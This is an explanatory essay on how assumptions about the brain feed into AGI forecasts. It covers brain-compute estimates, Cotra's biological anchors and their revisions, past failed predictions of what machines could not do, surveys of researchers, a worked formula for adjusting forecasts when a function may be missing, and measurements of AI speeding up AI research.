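AI systems' trouble learning an unfamiliar job is the failure that best matches a missing feature. Even with notes and corrections, Mistral Large still failed most of the banking requests it had failed without a memory. But updating a small model's weights also did little to teach it new facts about the world, so adding plasticity would not be enough by itself. Testers also rarely give models what a new employee gets, such as weeks of practice on varied cases and a colleague to ask.

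Models can learn some new techniques by reading about them. One problem in *TheoPhysEval* relies on a mathematical construction from a May 2026 paper, published about four months before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra solved the problem when it had web access. If the paper was too recent for its training data, the model presumably learned the method from its context. This is a modest example, because the model already knew the surrounding field.

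The models that could not load the washing machine in the humanoid test had a simulated body but lacked experience of using it. Their failure would be much better evidence that a system must grow up with a body if it persisted after thousands of practice sessions.

### Earlier claims about what machines could not do

People have often claimed that a machine would need some human trait to do a particular thing. Several of these claims were partly right, so their exact wording matters.

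In 1960 the linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel considered the sentence "The box was in the pen" in a story about a boy looking for his toy box. A reader knows that "pen" means a playpen because boxes do not fit inside writing pens. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" could work this out, because the computer would need a universal encyclopedia, which he considered hopeless. By about 2020, language models could interpret most sentences of this kind correctly. He was right that this takes broad knowledge of the world but wrong that no program could do it, since the models had absorbed that knowledge from text.

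Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) speculates that programs able to beat anyone at chess may exist, but "will not be exclusively chess players". They would be generally intelligent, and might decline a game because they would rather talk about poetry. Hofstadter changed his mind in 1996, after IBM's Deep Blue won a single game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. He told the *New York Times* that a program can bypass deep thinking in chess "the way you can fly without flapping your wings". In May 1997 Deep Blue, which could do nothing but play chess, beat Kasparov in a match.

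After Deep Blue's victory, attention turned to Go, which has far too many possible moves for the same kind of search. In July 1997 the *New York Times* suggested that a computer champion at Go would be a sign that AI was becoming as good as the real thing, and quoted the astrophysicist Piet Hut's guess that it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat humans at the game. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which could play only Go, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016.

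In a January 2022 podcast interview, Yann LeCun said that a machine trained only on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table. He believed that no text explains this. Within about a year, GPT-3.5, which was trained on text alone, was answering questions like this correctly. LeCun's broader claim, that text alone cannot produce human-level intelligence, remains open. The leading models are no longer a test of it, because they also train on images.

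A more recent claim concerned creativity. Mathematicians had long expected that a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, would need new concepts. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a proof in October 2026, and that experts who worked through it found only unexpected connections between familiar ideas.

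The roboticist Hans Moravec made a claim in 1988 that has held up better. He wrote that it is comparatively easy to make computers do well on intelligence tests, and "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. Machines have since become very good at recognising objects, but robot hands are still clumsy. His claim was about difficulty, so it belongs with claims of practical necessity.

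### What the record is worth

Critics can fairly answer that the abilities were narrower than people had supposed. Deep Blue showed that chess does not need general intelligence, but that is very little evidence about whether general intelligence needs a brain. Gebru and Bender (2026), two long-standing critics of the AI industry, make a similar point about recent models in *主張：「超知能」近づく？ AI企業の誇大宣伝にだまされるな*, arguing that the year's mathematical results were less novel than they looked. They wrote this before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which could not have been copied from the literature.

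This answer has become weaker since Deep Blue and AlphaGo, because a single language model now has many such abilities. Such a model may still work in an unfamiliar way. In her interview with Quanta Magazine, Melanie Mitchell calls AI a form of "alien intelligence" that works through non-human mechanisms. If she is right, that counts against the claim that these abilities require human mechanisms.

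A more serious problem is that this sample is not random, because people remember bold predictions that failed, especially when the failure made the news. Optimists have a poor record too. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do.

The list is also lopsided because a single machine can refute the claim that no machine will ever do something, while only a proof could confirm it. Without a proof, every such claim is either refuted or still open, so the share of refuted claims in any list will tend to grow even if some of the open ones are true.

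For these reasons, it would be a mistake to use the fraction of past claims that failed to estimate whether the next one will. The cases do discredit the common argument that because people use some trait to do a task, nothing could do the task without it. A fairer record would start with claims recorded before anyone knew the outcome, each with a stated test, such as Byrnes's prediction that today's kind of language model cannot build a billion-dollar company without human help.

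## How do assumptions about the brain enter forecasts of AGI?

Some forecasters use the brain to estimate how much computing general intelligence takes, then predict when developers will be able to afford that much. Others think the brain has something that current AI lacks, and estimate how long it will take someone to find it or a substitute for it.

### How much computing does a brain do?

Computation is usually measured in FLOP, each of which is one addition, multiplication or similar step on a pair of numbers. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, estimated how many FLOP per second would be enough to do any cognitive task a human brain can. Carlsmith worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and consulted more than 30 experts.

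The method Carlsmith trusts most counts signals between cells. A brain has about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each receives a spike between once every ten seconds and once a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arrive at synapses every second. Modelling the effect of one arrival might take 1 to 100 FLOP, so the whole brain comes to between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Carlsmith thinks learning probably fits in the same range. He expects other kinds of signalling to add little, mostly because they are slower, less precise or rarer than spikes.

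Another method estimates the brain's computing power by scaling up from a part of the brain whose job computers can already do. A good image classifier of the time used about 10⁹ FLOP per picture, or 10¹⁰ FLOP per second at the human rate of ten pictures a second. Carlsmith guessed that truly human-level recognition would take a hundred times more, and that recognition uses between 0.01% and 0.1% of the brain's capacity. This gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second for the whole brain, though Carlsmith calls these guesses "very made-up".

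Landauer's principle suggests that a computer running on the brain's 20 watts could do at most about 7 × 10²¹ ordinary FLOP per second. This physical limit isn't strict, because a system can in theory compute while erasing very few bits.

Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match the human brain's performance on tasks, and put the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed at under 10%. A single Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip released in 2022, does about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. If Carlsmith is right, the necessary hardware is already common, and the hard part is creating the software.

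These figures are estimates of how much computing is enough, and less might also work. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a bridge by counting the bricks in an old one, when a better design might use far fewer. So even a very high estimate for the brain would not show that AGI needs that much computing.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used Carlsmith's estimate to forecast when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that changes the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did. She pictured a system that could do almost everything a remote worker can, which is close to AGI defined by cognitive work.

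Cotra estimated how many FLOP it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020, and how fast better methods would reduce that number. She then estimated how quickly the largest affordable training run would grow as chips got cheaper and companies spent more. The forecast is the date when the affordable amount overtakes the required amount. According to Epoch AI's summary, the framework treats computing as a key bottleneck to AI progress.

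For her main estimates, the number of FLOP needed for training is

F × H × N,

where F is the FLOP the model uses per second of experience, H is the length of one training example in seconds, and N is the number of examples. Cotra set F at about 10¹⁶, ten times her figure for the brain, on the assumption that engineers' designs would be less efficient than evolution's. She gave the model about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

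Cotra's formula for N was more complicated, but assuming one example per parameter shows how much the length of an example matters. Training takes about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP if each example lasts a second, about 10³⁴ if it lasts an hour, and about 10³⁸ if it lasts a year. Cotra called this length her biggest source of uncertainty. It depends on whether a model can learn long-term skills from short exercises, which we can't find out by counting neurons.

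She combined this approach with three others, each based on a different biological quantity, and gave each a probability of being roughly right:

| Anchor | What sets the amount of training | Typical estimate in FLOP | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computing one brain does by age 32, times 1,000 | 10²⁷ | 5% |
| Short examples | A brain-sized model that learns from seconds or minutes of experience | 10³¹ | 20% |
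| Genome | A model with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium examples | A brain-sized model that learns from hours or days | 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long examples | A brain-sized model that learns from months or years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All the computing done by animals since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than evolution used | Unknown | 10% |

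The evolution figure is about 10¹⁶ seconds since neurons appeared multiplied by roughly 10²⁵ FLOP per second for all the animals alive at a typical moment, most of them tiny and wormlike. Cotra multiplied the lifetime figure by 1,000 because the models of 2020 learned much less efficiently than children. GPT-3, for instance, was trained on about a hundred human lifetimes' worth of text. She gave the lifetime anchor only 5% of the weight, partly because it implied that a few million dollars of computing might already be enough, in which case she thought some company would have done it.

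### How the forecast changed

In 2020 Cotra gave transformative AI about a 15% chance by 2036 and a 50% chance by about 2050. In August 2022 she moved the 15% point to 2030 and the 50% point to about 2040, mainly because she had come to think that automating most AI research would be enough to transform the economy, since the resulting systems could then develop the rest. Automating research is a narrower job, which a model could probably learn from shorter examples. This reason had little to do with the brain. She has since given even odds of a less demanding milestone by 2031 or 2032.

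Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that most of the Bio Anchors report's premises held up well, including the assumption that larger models would keep improving, but that its headline date in the 2050s is no longer plausible. It says most forecasts now fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s.

Much of the error came from underestimating how quickly training methods would improve. Cotra expected better methods to halve the required computing every two or three years, which would reduce it by a factor of four to eight in six years. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that, for language models, the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of about 500 in six years.

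The framework could also produce very different dates from the same biological assumptions. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the forecasting group AI Futures Project, recalls putting his own values into Cotra's spreadsheet at the time and getting a median of about 2030, twenty years earlier than hers. Carlsmith's estimate has had less scrutiny of this kind. Coefficient Giving still publishes it and notes that some content may be outdated, but gives no new figure.

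### Have AI systems already used as much computing as a brain?

Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain doing 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would do

10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOP

by the age of thirty. For years outsiders could only guess how this compared with the leading AI models, because developers rarely published figures. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer released some. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with under 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion thread on the forum LessWrong, the total includes reinforcement learning as well as the initial training on text.

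The comparison depends heavily on how much detail of the neuron matters:

| FLOP per second for the brain | Assumption | Total over 10⁹ seconds | Compared with 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | Low end of Carlsmith's count of signals | 10²² | 10,000 times less |
| 10¹⁵ | Carlsmith's central estimate | 10²⁴ | 100 times less |
| 10¹⁷ | High end of the count | 10²⁶ | The same |
| 10¹⁸ | Detailed neuron dynamics multiply the central estimate by 1,000 | 10²⁷ | 10 times more |
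| 10²¹ | Each neuron needs its own deep network to imitate it | 10³⁰ | 10,000 times more |

The last row scales up Beniaguev and colleagues' imitation of a single cortical cell, an approach Carlsmith mentions. The resulting estimate is probably much too high, because the imitation included details the brain may never use.

If the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, the central estimate, then a Claude model trained with even a tenth of the 10²⁶-operation ceiling has used about ten times as much computation as a thirty-year-old's brain. Yet the model can't learn an unfamiliar job the way a thirty-year-old can. This may be because the brain learns far more from each operation, as Byrnes and Sutton would expect, or because it performs far more than 10¹⁵ operations a second, as people who emphasize the complexity of neurons would expect.

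If the second explanation is right and the factor is a thousand, the target becomes 10²⁷ FLOP. This is only a modest obstacle, about ten times the ceiling for most of the 2026 Claude models. In a reply to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir Nesov notes that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more than 10²⁶. Anthropic has put off training its next, larger model until January 2027, and Nesov guesses that it will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷. So a single company could pass the target in 2027, even under one of the strongest versions of the argument from neurons. Only a target of something like the 10³⁰ in the last row would be well out of reach.

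Kaplan's figure also fits poorly with Cotra's probabilities. If methods have become about 500 times more efficient since 2020, a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 is equivalent to one trained with about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP using 2020 methods. That is much closer to the lifetime anchor, to which she gave a 5% probability, than to the medium-length anchor, which she thought most likely. Models in this range already finish software projects that take people days. If modestly scaling up such models produces AGI, the anchors requiring the least compute will have been the most accurate. But the 500-fold figure extends Ho and colleagues' estimate, which covers only 2012 to 2023, and may not be reliable for 2026.

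Total FLOP may be a poor measure of how close a system is to AGI. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) describes Kaplan's comparison of Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. The models predicted text almost equally well after their initial training, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities because reinforcement learning had improved the later ones. Kaplan credits most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, though he still calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

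### Yudkowsky's objection

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued against the whole approach in a December 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He thought AGI would probably use computation very differently from a brain, so knowing how much a brain uses is almost no help in estimating how much AGI will need. He pointed out that the human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with that much power.

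Forecasting AGI from the brain's computing speed had already failed once. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the brain performs about 10¹³ operations a second and expected supercomputers to match it by 2010. Japan's Earth Simulator passed that speed in 2002, but nobody knew how to program it to be intelligent.

Yudkowsky also thought Cotra's date looked suspicious. Cotra's 2020 report put human-level AI in about 2050, which fits the science-fiction writer Charles Platt's joke that every forecast puts it thirty years away. *Bio Anchors*, a wiki page about the debate, reproduces the reply Yudkowsky imagined from Open Philanthropy, that a sound method might give 2050 in whatever year it was used, and that its publication in 2020 might be a coincidence. The page first counts similar dates from surveys and forecasting sites in Cotra's favour, but later raises the possibility that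 everyone is adjusting their numbers to match Platt's rule.

Cotra's later forecasts do not fit the rule that forecasters always say thirty years. In 2022 she said 2040, which was 18 years away, rather than 2052, and she has shortened her forecast again since.

The objection about resources is harder to answer. Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy at the time, replies in Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard, but defends the anchors as a way to set bounds on the date of AGI. The evolution anchor might provide one such bound. If training with 10⁴¹ FLOP would almost certainly produce AGI, then AGI is unlikely to arrive long after developers can afford that much computation, however they build it.

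This defence works only for upper bounds, because the brain's total can suggest how much computing would be enough but cannot show that less would fail. Yudkowsky was criticising people who expected AGI around the time computers matched the brain, but his objection applies equally to the argument that AGI must be distant because neurons are complicated.

### Forecasts from people who think something is missing

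People who expect a new ingredient to be necessary have also given dates, and none of the five below puts AGI out of reach.

Dwarkesh Patel made two even-odds bets in June 2025. He bet that by 2028 an AI would be able to do a small business's taxes from start to finish as well as a competent manager, and that by 2032 an AI would learn on the job as easily as a person, for any white-collar work. In December 2025 he expected human-level learning on the job to take another five to ten years, which is consistent with the second bet.

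Demis Hassabis said in March 2025 that AGI was five to ten years away, or roughly 2030 to 2035. In April 2026, 24matins reported that he expected it as early as 2028. He still named continual learning as an obstacle, which suggests that he expects someone to overcome it soon.

**Yann LeCun** said in October 2024 that the design he favours, in which a machine learns a model of the world, would take years, if not a decade, to get working. In March 2025 he expected it to work on a small scale within three to five years, after which researchers would have to scale it up to reach human level.

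**Richard Sutton** gave his best-known forecast in January 2015: a 25% chance of human-level AI by 2030, a 50% chance by 2040, and a 10% chance that it never arrives. This was two years before the transformer, and he was much more optimistic than the average researcher for most of the time since.

**Steven Byrnes** expects AGI in 5 to 25 years, or about 2031 to 2051 counting from late 2026. He thinks language models will level off before they reach AGI, but at the end of 2025 he acknowledged that they had not leveled off yet.

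These dates overlap heavily with those of people who think no ingredient is missing. One reason is that all five think the missing ingredient is a method engineers can invent, and none thinks it has to be biological tissue. Recent progress in AI makes most of them optimistic about how soon that will happen. Another reason is that the forecasts are about different things. Patel's 2032 date is about office work, while a system that met LeCun's standard would also have to understand the physical world at least as well as an animal does.

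The dates therefore can't show how much delay a missing ingredient adds. Estimating that delay would take two forecasts from the same person, one assuming the ingredient is necessary and one assuming it isn't.

### What surveys of researchers asked

A panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), one of the main professional societies in the field, published a survey in March 2025. Of its 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

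This is good evidence that many researchers then expected to need new ideas, but little evidence of which ones. The 76% could include people who think AI needs a body and people who want it to use formal logic, which has nothing to do with biology. The meaning of "current approaches" has also changed. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers was new to leading models in late 2024, and by 2026 it accounted for much of their progress.

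In a larger survey in autumn 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The researchers' combined forecast was a 50% chance of this by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a similar survey the year before.

The researchers also asked some respondents when it would be possible to automate every occupation, and the answer was 2116. A machine that can do every task can do every job, so the two dates should be close, but they are 69 years apart. Forecasts this sensitive to wording are of little use for judging a delay of five or ten years, which is what an argument about a missing ingredient might produce.

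### Forecasts without the brain

Forecasting platforms must define AGI precisely, and some of their definitions include a biological feature, such as the ability to handle objects. In a long-running Metaculus question about the first general AI system, a system must pass a long conversational test, answer hard exam questions, write working code and assemble a complicated model car. In December 2024, forecasters gave a 50% chance that such a system would arrive by about 2031. Because of the model car, the forecast depends on progress in robot hands as well as reasoning, so a system that could do all of a lawyer's or programmer's work might still not qualify.

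AI companies have tended to define AGI in ways that don't require a body. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defines this as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, including biology, engineering and writing, and has all the interfaces available to a person working remotely, such as a keyboard, video and internet access (quoted in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*).

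The definition also includes the ability to prove unsolved mathematical theorems, which Claude demonstrated within the predicted period. Other parts are still in doubt, particularly work whose quality nobody can check quickly.

The newest detailed forecasts from research groups rely on how AI systems perform and leave out the brain. AI Futures predicts when an "automated coder" will exist, meaning an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Like Cotra's model, its model includes an amount of computing that developers must reach, but it sets that amount by extrapolating METR's measurements of time horizons. In a mid-2026 update, the group moved its forecasts slightly earlier and said it had become somewhat more confident in them.

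A forecast that extrapolates METR's time horizons doesn't depend on how much computing a neuron does, but it can still be wrong if some other feature of the brain matters. METR mostly measures software tasks that a model can finish using its context and notes. If long careers, physical work or research without quick feedback require a function that these tasks don't test, time horizons could keep growing for years even if models lack that function.

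## How far should a necessity argument move a forecast?

A forecaster who hears a good argument that AI lacks some function of the brain has to decide how many percentage points the argument is worth. Three estimates give a rough answer:

1. The chance that AGI requires the function.
2. The chance that current methods do not already supply it, assuming that AGI does require it.
3. The number of years by which supplying it would delay AGI.

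Multiplying the first two gives b, the chance that the missing function delays AGI. The third is d. If P(T) is the chance that AGI exists by year T when nothing is missing, the revised chance is

P′(T) = (1 − b)P(T) + bP(T − d).

The first term covers the case in which the function is no obstacle and the original forecast stands. The second covers the case in which the whole forecast shifts d years later. With a three-year delay, for example, the chance of AGI by 2035 equals the original forecast's chance of AGI by 2032.

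The first estimate should be about the function, not the biological mechanism, because a functional equivalent would remove the delay. It should include practical necessity, since an unaffordable cost would delay AGI just as much.

The third estimate is the easiest to get wrong, because d is only the time spent waiting for the missing ingredient after everything else is ready, not the total time it takes to invent it. If everything else will be ready in 2032 and researchers solve continual learning in 2030, d is zero, however hard the problem was.

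### Two worked cases

Suppose a forecaster defines AGI by cognitive work and starts with a zero chance of it by the end of 2026, 25% by 2029, 50% by 2032, 70% by 2035, 85% by 2040 and 95% by 2050, with the chance rising linearly between those dates. These figures and all the inputs below are illustrative.

For continual plasticity, the function is getting better at a job through experience. The forecaster might put the chance that AGI requires it at 0.7, because most definitions include learning new work. The chance that current methods lack it might be 0.4, because notes, long contexts and frequent retraining may already do enough. Three years is a plausible delay, since several methods partly work in small models. Then b is 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, and

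P′(2035) = 0.72 × 0.70 + 0.28 × 0.50 ≈ 0.64.

For spikes, the chance that AGI requires them might be 0.03, because ordinary networks can reproduce what spiking ones do. If AGI does require them, current methods almost certainly lack them, so the second estimate is 0.95. The delay might be 15 years, because developers would need new chips and new training methods. Here b is 0.0285, and T − d is 2020, when the chance was zero:

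P′(2035) = 0.9715 × 0.70 + 0.0285 × 0 ≈ 0.68.

| Year | Baseline | Continual plasticity (28% chance of a 3-year delay) | Spikes (2.85% chance of a 15-year delay) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 25% | 18% | 24% |
| 2032 | 50% | 43% | 49% |
| 2035 | 70% | 64% | 68% |
| 2040 | 85% | 82% | 83% |
| 2050 | 95% | 94% | 94% |

Someone could be 70% sure that AGI must learn from experience and still have reason to lower the 2035 figure by only six percentage points. The size of that reduction depends mostly on the other two estimates. Replacing the fixed three-year delay with an even chance of one year or five changes the 2035 figure by only half a point.

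### Short delays and long ones

The average delay is b times d, or about 0.84 years for continual plasticity. A 2.8% chance of a 30-year delay has the same average but a very different effect.

The likely short delay moves the median, the year by which AGI has a 50% chance of existing, from 2032 to about 2033. The unlikely long delay moves it by less than three months, because it affects only 2.8% of the possible outcomes, which can't shift the median far however late they fall. The long delay has a larger effect on the chance of no AGI by 2050, raising it from 5% to 7.7%, while the short delay raises it to 5.8%.

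Claims that AGI must be alive, or that it needs synthetic biology, mostly affect the tail of the forecast. If the missing ingredient would never arrive, the second term disappears and P′(T) = (1 − b)P(T). A forecaster who gives such a claim a 5% chance of being right should lower the 2035 figure from 70% to 66.5% and cap the forecast for every year at 95%. The median would move about five months later.

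### Several missing features

Suppose the forecaster also worries that AI lacks drives of its own, and assigns that worry the same three numbers as continual plasticity. Each argument alone lowers the 2035 forecast by 5.6 percentage points. Subtracting both would leave 58.8%, which is probably too low for two reasons.

The first is that researchers can work on both problems at once. If both functions arrive three years late, AGI is three years late, not six. With parallel work and two unrelated arguments, the figure is 60.4%.

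The arguments also tend to be right or wrong together. If brains learn in some way that engineers have badly underestimated, both functions are probably missing, and one discovery might supply both. If the arguments were always right or wrong together, the second would add nothing to the first, and the figure would stay at 64.4%.

Delays add up when one problem can't be discovered until another is solved. For example, nobody can find out how well a model chooses what to learn over several years until a model can learn for that long. A forecaster who expects many such problems should use a longer d for the first one to allow for them.

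### Counting the same gap twice

The formula needs a baseline forecast made on the assumption that nothing is missing, and many published forecasts were not made that way. Demis Hassabis's date, for example, presumably includes the time needed to solve continual learning, so moving it later because models cannot learn continually would count the same gap twice.

A reader needs to change such a forecast only if they disagree with its author about the size of the gap. If the author used a b of 0.20 for continual plasticity and the reader prefers 0.28, with the same three-year delay, the reader should subtract only 0.08 × 20 = 1.6 points from the 2035 figure.

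The same mistake is easy to make with a trend. The models behind the growth in time horizons that Kinniment and colleagues measured usually ran with fixed weights, so the trend already reflects any loss of performance that fixed weights caused. A forecaster extending the trend does not need to subtract that loss again unless it is about to grow.

The lack of continual plasticity could hold models back more as tasks get longer. A model's context and notes may be enough for a 27-hour project but not for a job that takes two years to master. So when the baseline comes from a trend, the second estimate should be the chance that the trend will stop short of AGI because the function is missing. If that chance is 0.2 instead of 0.4, the argument from continual plasticity lowers the 2035 forecast to about 67% instead of 64%.

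Forecasts that start from the brain's computing power carry less risk of double counting. In her 2020 report, Ajeya Cotra mostly assumed that the training methods of the time would work with large enough models, so a reader who thinks those methods lack something can add a delay without counting it twice.

### How quickly could researchers supply a missing function?

Progress in AI has sometimes been quick and sometimes slow. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI had used it to build GPT-3 by 2020. Psychologists described catastrophic forgetting in 1989, and developers still avoid it mainly by keeping weights fixed. The slow case may be a poor guide, because for most of those years there was no large model worth updating and little money in solving the problem.

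AI systems now do some of the research, which could shorten the delay. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much its coding agents help. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), in October agents completed an estimated 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers may also have become better at choosing which tasks to delegate, which would raise the rates without any change in the agents.

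The success rate depends heavily on the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents failed 75% of complex tasks involving inference code, the software that runs a finished model. The OpenAI staff whom the company interviewed also criticised the agents' research judgment, and credited people with the ideas they discussed from the development of GPT-6 Astra. They said that OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Finding a missing ingredient depends on ideas as well as code, so the staff's accounts matter more here than the completion rates.

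The most detailed outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Rundown AI, its main finding was that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from growing over the next year.

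This was faster than some well-informed people had expected. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers would have to improve their methods to double the pace of progress. Progress comes from more computing power and better methods. If each supplied half of the earlier progress and only the methods sped up, they would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty.

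Finding better methods in turn takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally,

rate of discovery = √(labour × computing).

If computing stays the same, doubling the rate takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Each discovery also makes the next one harder to find, so Cotra guesses that AI now multiplies the researchers' labour by about ten. Anthropic staff informally estimate that the figure is about 12.

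Staff estimates are weak evidence. METR (2026), reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report, gave little weight to a staff survey, partly because the sample was small and people find such questions hard to answer accurately. OpenAI's survey suggests a smaller gain, about 1.7 times. Its median respondent would give up 40% of the team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents, which implies that six people with agents are worth ten without.

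Google reached a different conclusion about its own work. Its October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although agents are automating parts of it. Both companies' results could be right. If writing code takes half of a researcher's time and agents make it instantaneous, the research goes at most twice as fast, and it may not go faster at all if experiments are waiting for computers. In late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described as Google DeepMind's chief in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities.

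The two views give quite different values of d. Suppose a missing function would delay AGI by three years at the old pace of research. If Cotra's tenfold gain in labour applies, discovery is √10, or about 3.2, times as fast, and the delay shrinks to roughly one year. The 2035 figure for continual plasticity would then rise from 64% to 68%. If Google's finding is a better guide, the delay stays at three years.

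The speed-up would also bring the baseline forward, so a forecaster should assume the same pace of research in the baseline and in any adjustment to it. It would also help more with some features than others. Work on continual learning suits AI agents well because researchers can score an attempt by testing whether the model keeps its old skills. It is harder to score whether a model chooses worthwhile goals. New chips for spiking networks would still have to be manufactured, and robot hands would still need physical trials.

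### How a sceptic and an optimist would fill in the table

The next table gives two sets of inputs for AGI defined by cognitive work. Each cell lists the chance that AGI requires the function, the chance that current methods lack it, and the delay. "Points lost" is how much each argument alone subtracts from the baseline of 70% by 2035.

| Feature, and the function at issue | Sceptic | Points lost | Optimist | Points lost |
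|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continual plasticity: improving through experience | 0.9 × 0.8, 6 years | 32.4 | 0.5 × 0.2, 1 year | 0.7 |
| Neuromodulation: drives that select goals | 0.5 × 0.7, 5 years | 12.8 | 0.3 × 0.2, 1 year | 0.4 |
| Embodiment: learning by acting on the world | 0.4 × 0.6, 8 years | 14.8 | 0.05 × 0.5, 2 years | 0.3 |
| Recurrence: taking as many steps as a problem needs | 0.9 × 0.3, 3 years | 5.4 | 0.9 × 0.02, 1 year | 0.1 |
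| Spikes: precise timing and sparse signals | 0.1 × 0.95, 15 years | 6.7 | 0.005 × 0.95, 10 years | 0.3 |

Subtracting all 72 points of the sceptic's losses would make the chance of AGI by 2035 less than zero. If researchers work on all five problems in parallel and the arguments are unrelated, the sceptic's figure is about 25%. If the arguments are right or wrong together as often as the numbers allow, it is about 33%. The optimist's figure is 68% or 69% either way.

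The two agree completely that AGI must be able to take as many steps as a problem needs, but they disagree about whether writing out the steps already provides this ability. The optimist is nearly certain that it does.

Most of the gap between the sceptic and the optimist comes from continual plasticity. On that argument alone, the sceptic's figure for 2035 is 38%. Replacing the sceptic's estimates with the optimist's one at a time raises it to 52% for the chance that AGI requires the function, 62% for the chance that current methods lack it, and 65% for the one-year delay. Philosophers focus most on whether general intelligence needs to keep learning, but here that matters less than whether notes and retraining are good enough and how soon someone could improve on them.

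The sceptic's table also carries a greater risk of double counting. It makes sense if the baseline comes from someone who thinks nothing is missing. If the baseline is a trend in what fixed-weight models can do, the 0.8 has to be the chance that lacking the function will soon stop the trend, which is a much bolder claim than a 0.8 chance that current methods lack it.

### What should change the inputs

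Each input responds to different evidence. For continual plasticity, the most useful observations would be these:

| Input | Should raise it | Should lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AGI requires the function | Models trained in advance for a job keep losing to experienced people because every workplace is different | Developers train in so many skills before release that models do unfamiliar jobs well on the first day |
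| Chance that current methods lack it | Agents with good notes stop improving after a few weeks while people in the same job keep getting better | Agents with notes and weekly retraining improve as much in six months as a new employee does |
| Length of the delay | Methods that work in small models keep failing in large ones | A leading developer releases a model that learns each customer's work and keeps its old skills |

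The first estimate for spikes should rise if networks with real spike timing need much less data than ordinary ones. The first estimate for embodiment should rise if thousands of hours of practice in simulated bodies make models better at reasoning about things other than movement, and fall if the practice improves only their movement. Evidence about the pace of AI research affects every delay. The most relevant evidence would be a measured speed-up on open-ended research at several companies, since METR's result mainly covers tasks with clear answers.

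Time horizons could help with the second estimate if evaluators split the tasks into two sets matched for length, one that a person could do with existing skills and one that requires learning a new skill. If horizons flattened only on the second set, the likely cause would be a missing form of learning. If they flattened on both, the cause would more likely be something general, such as a shortage of computing power.

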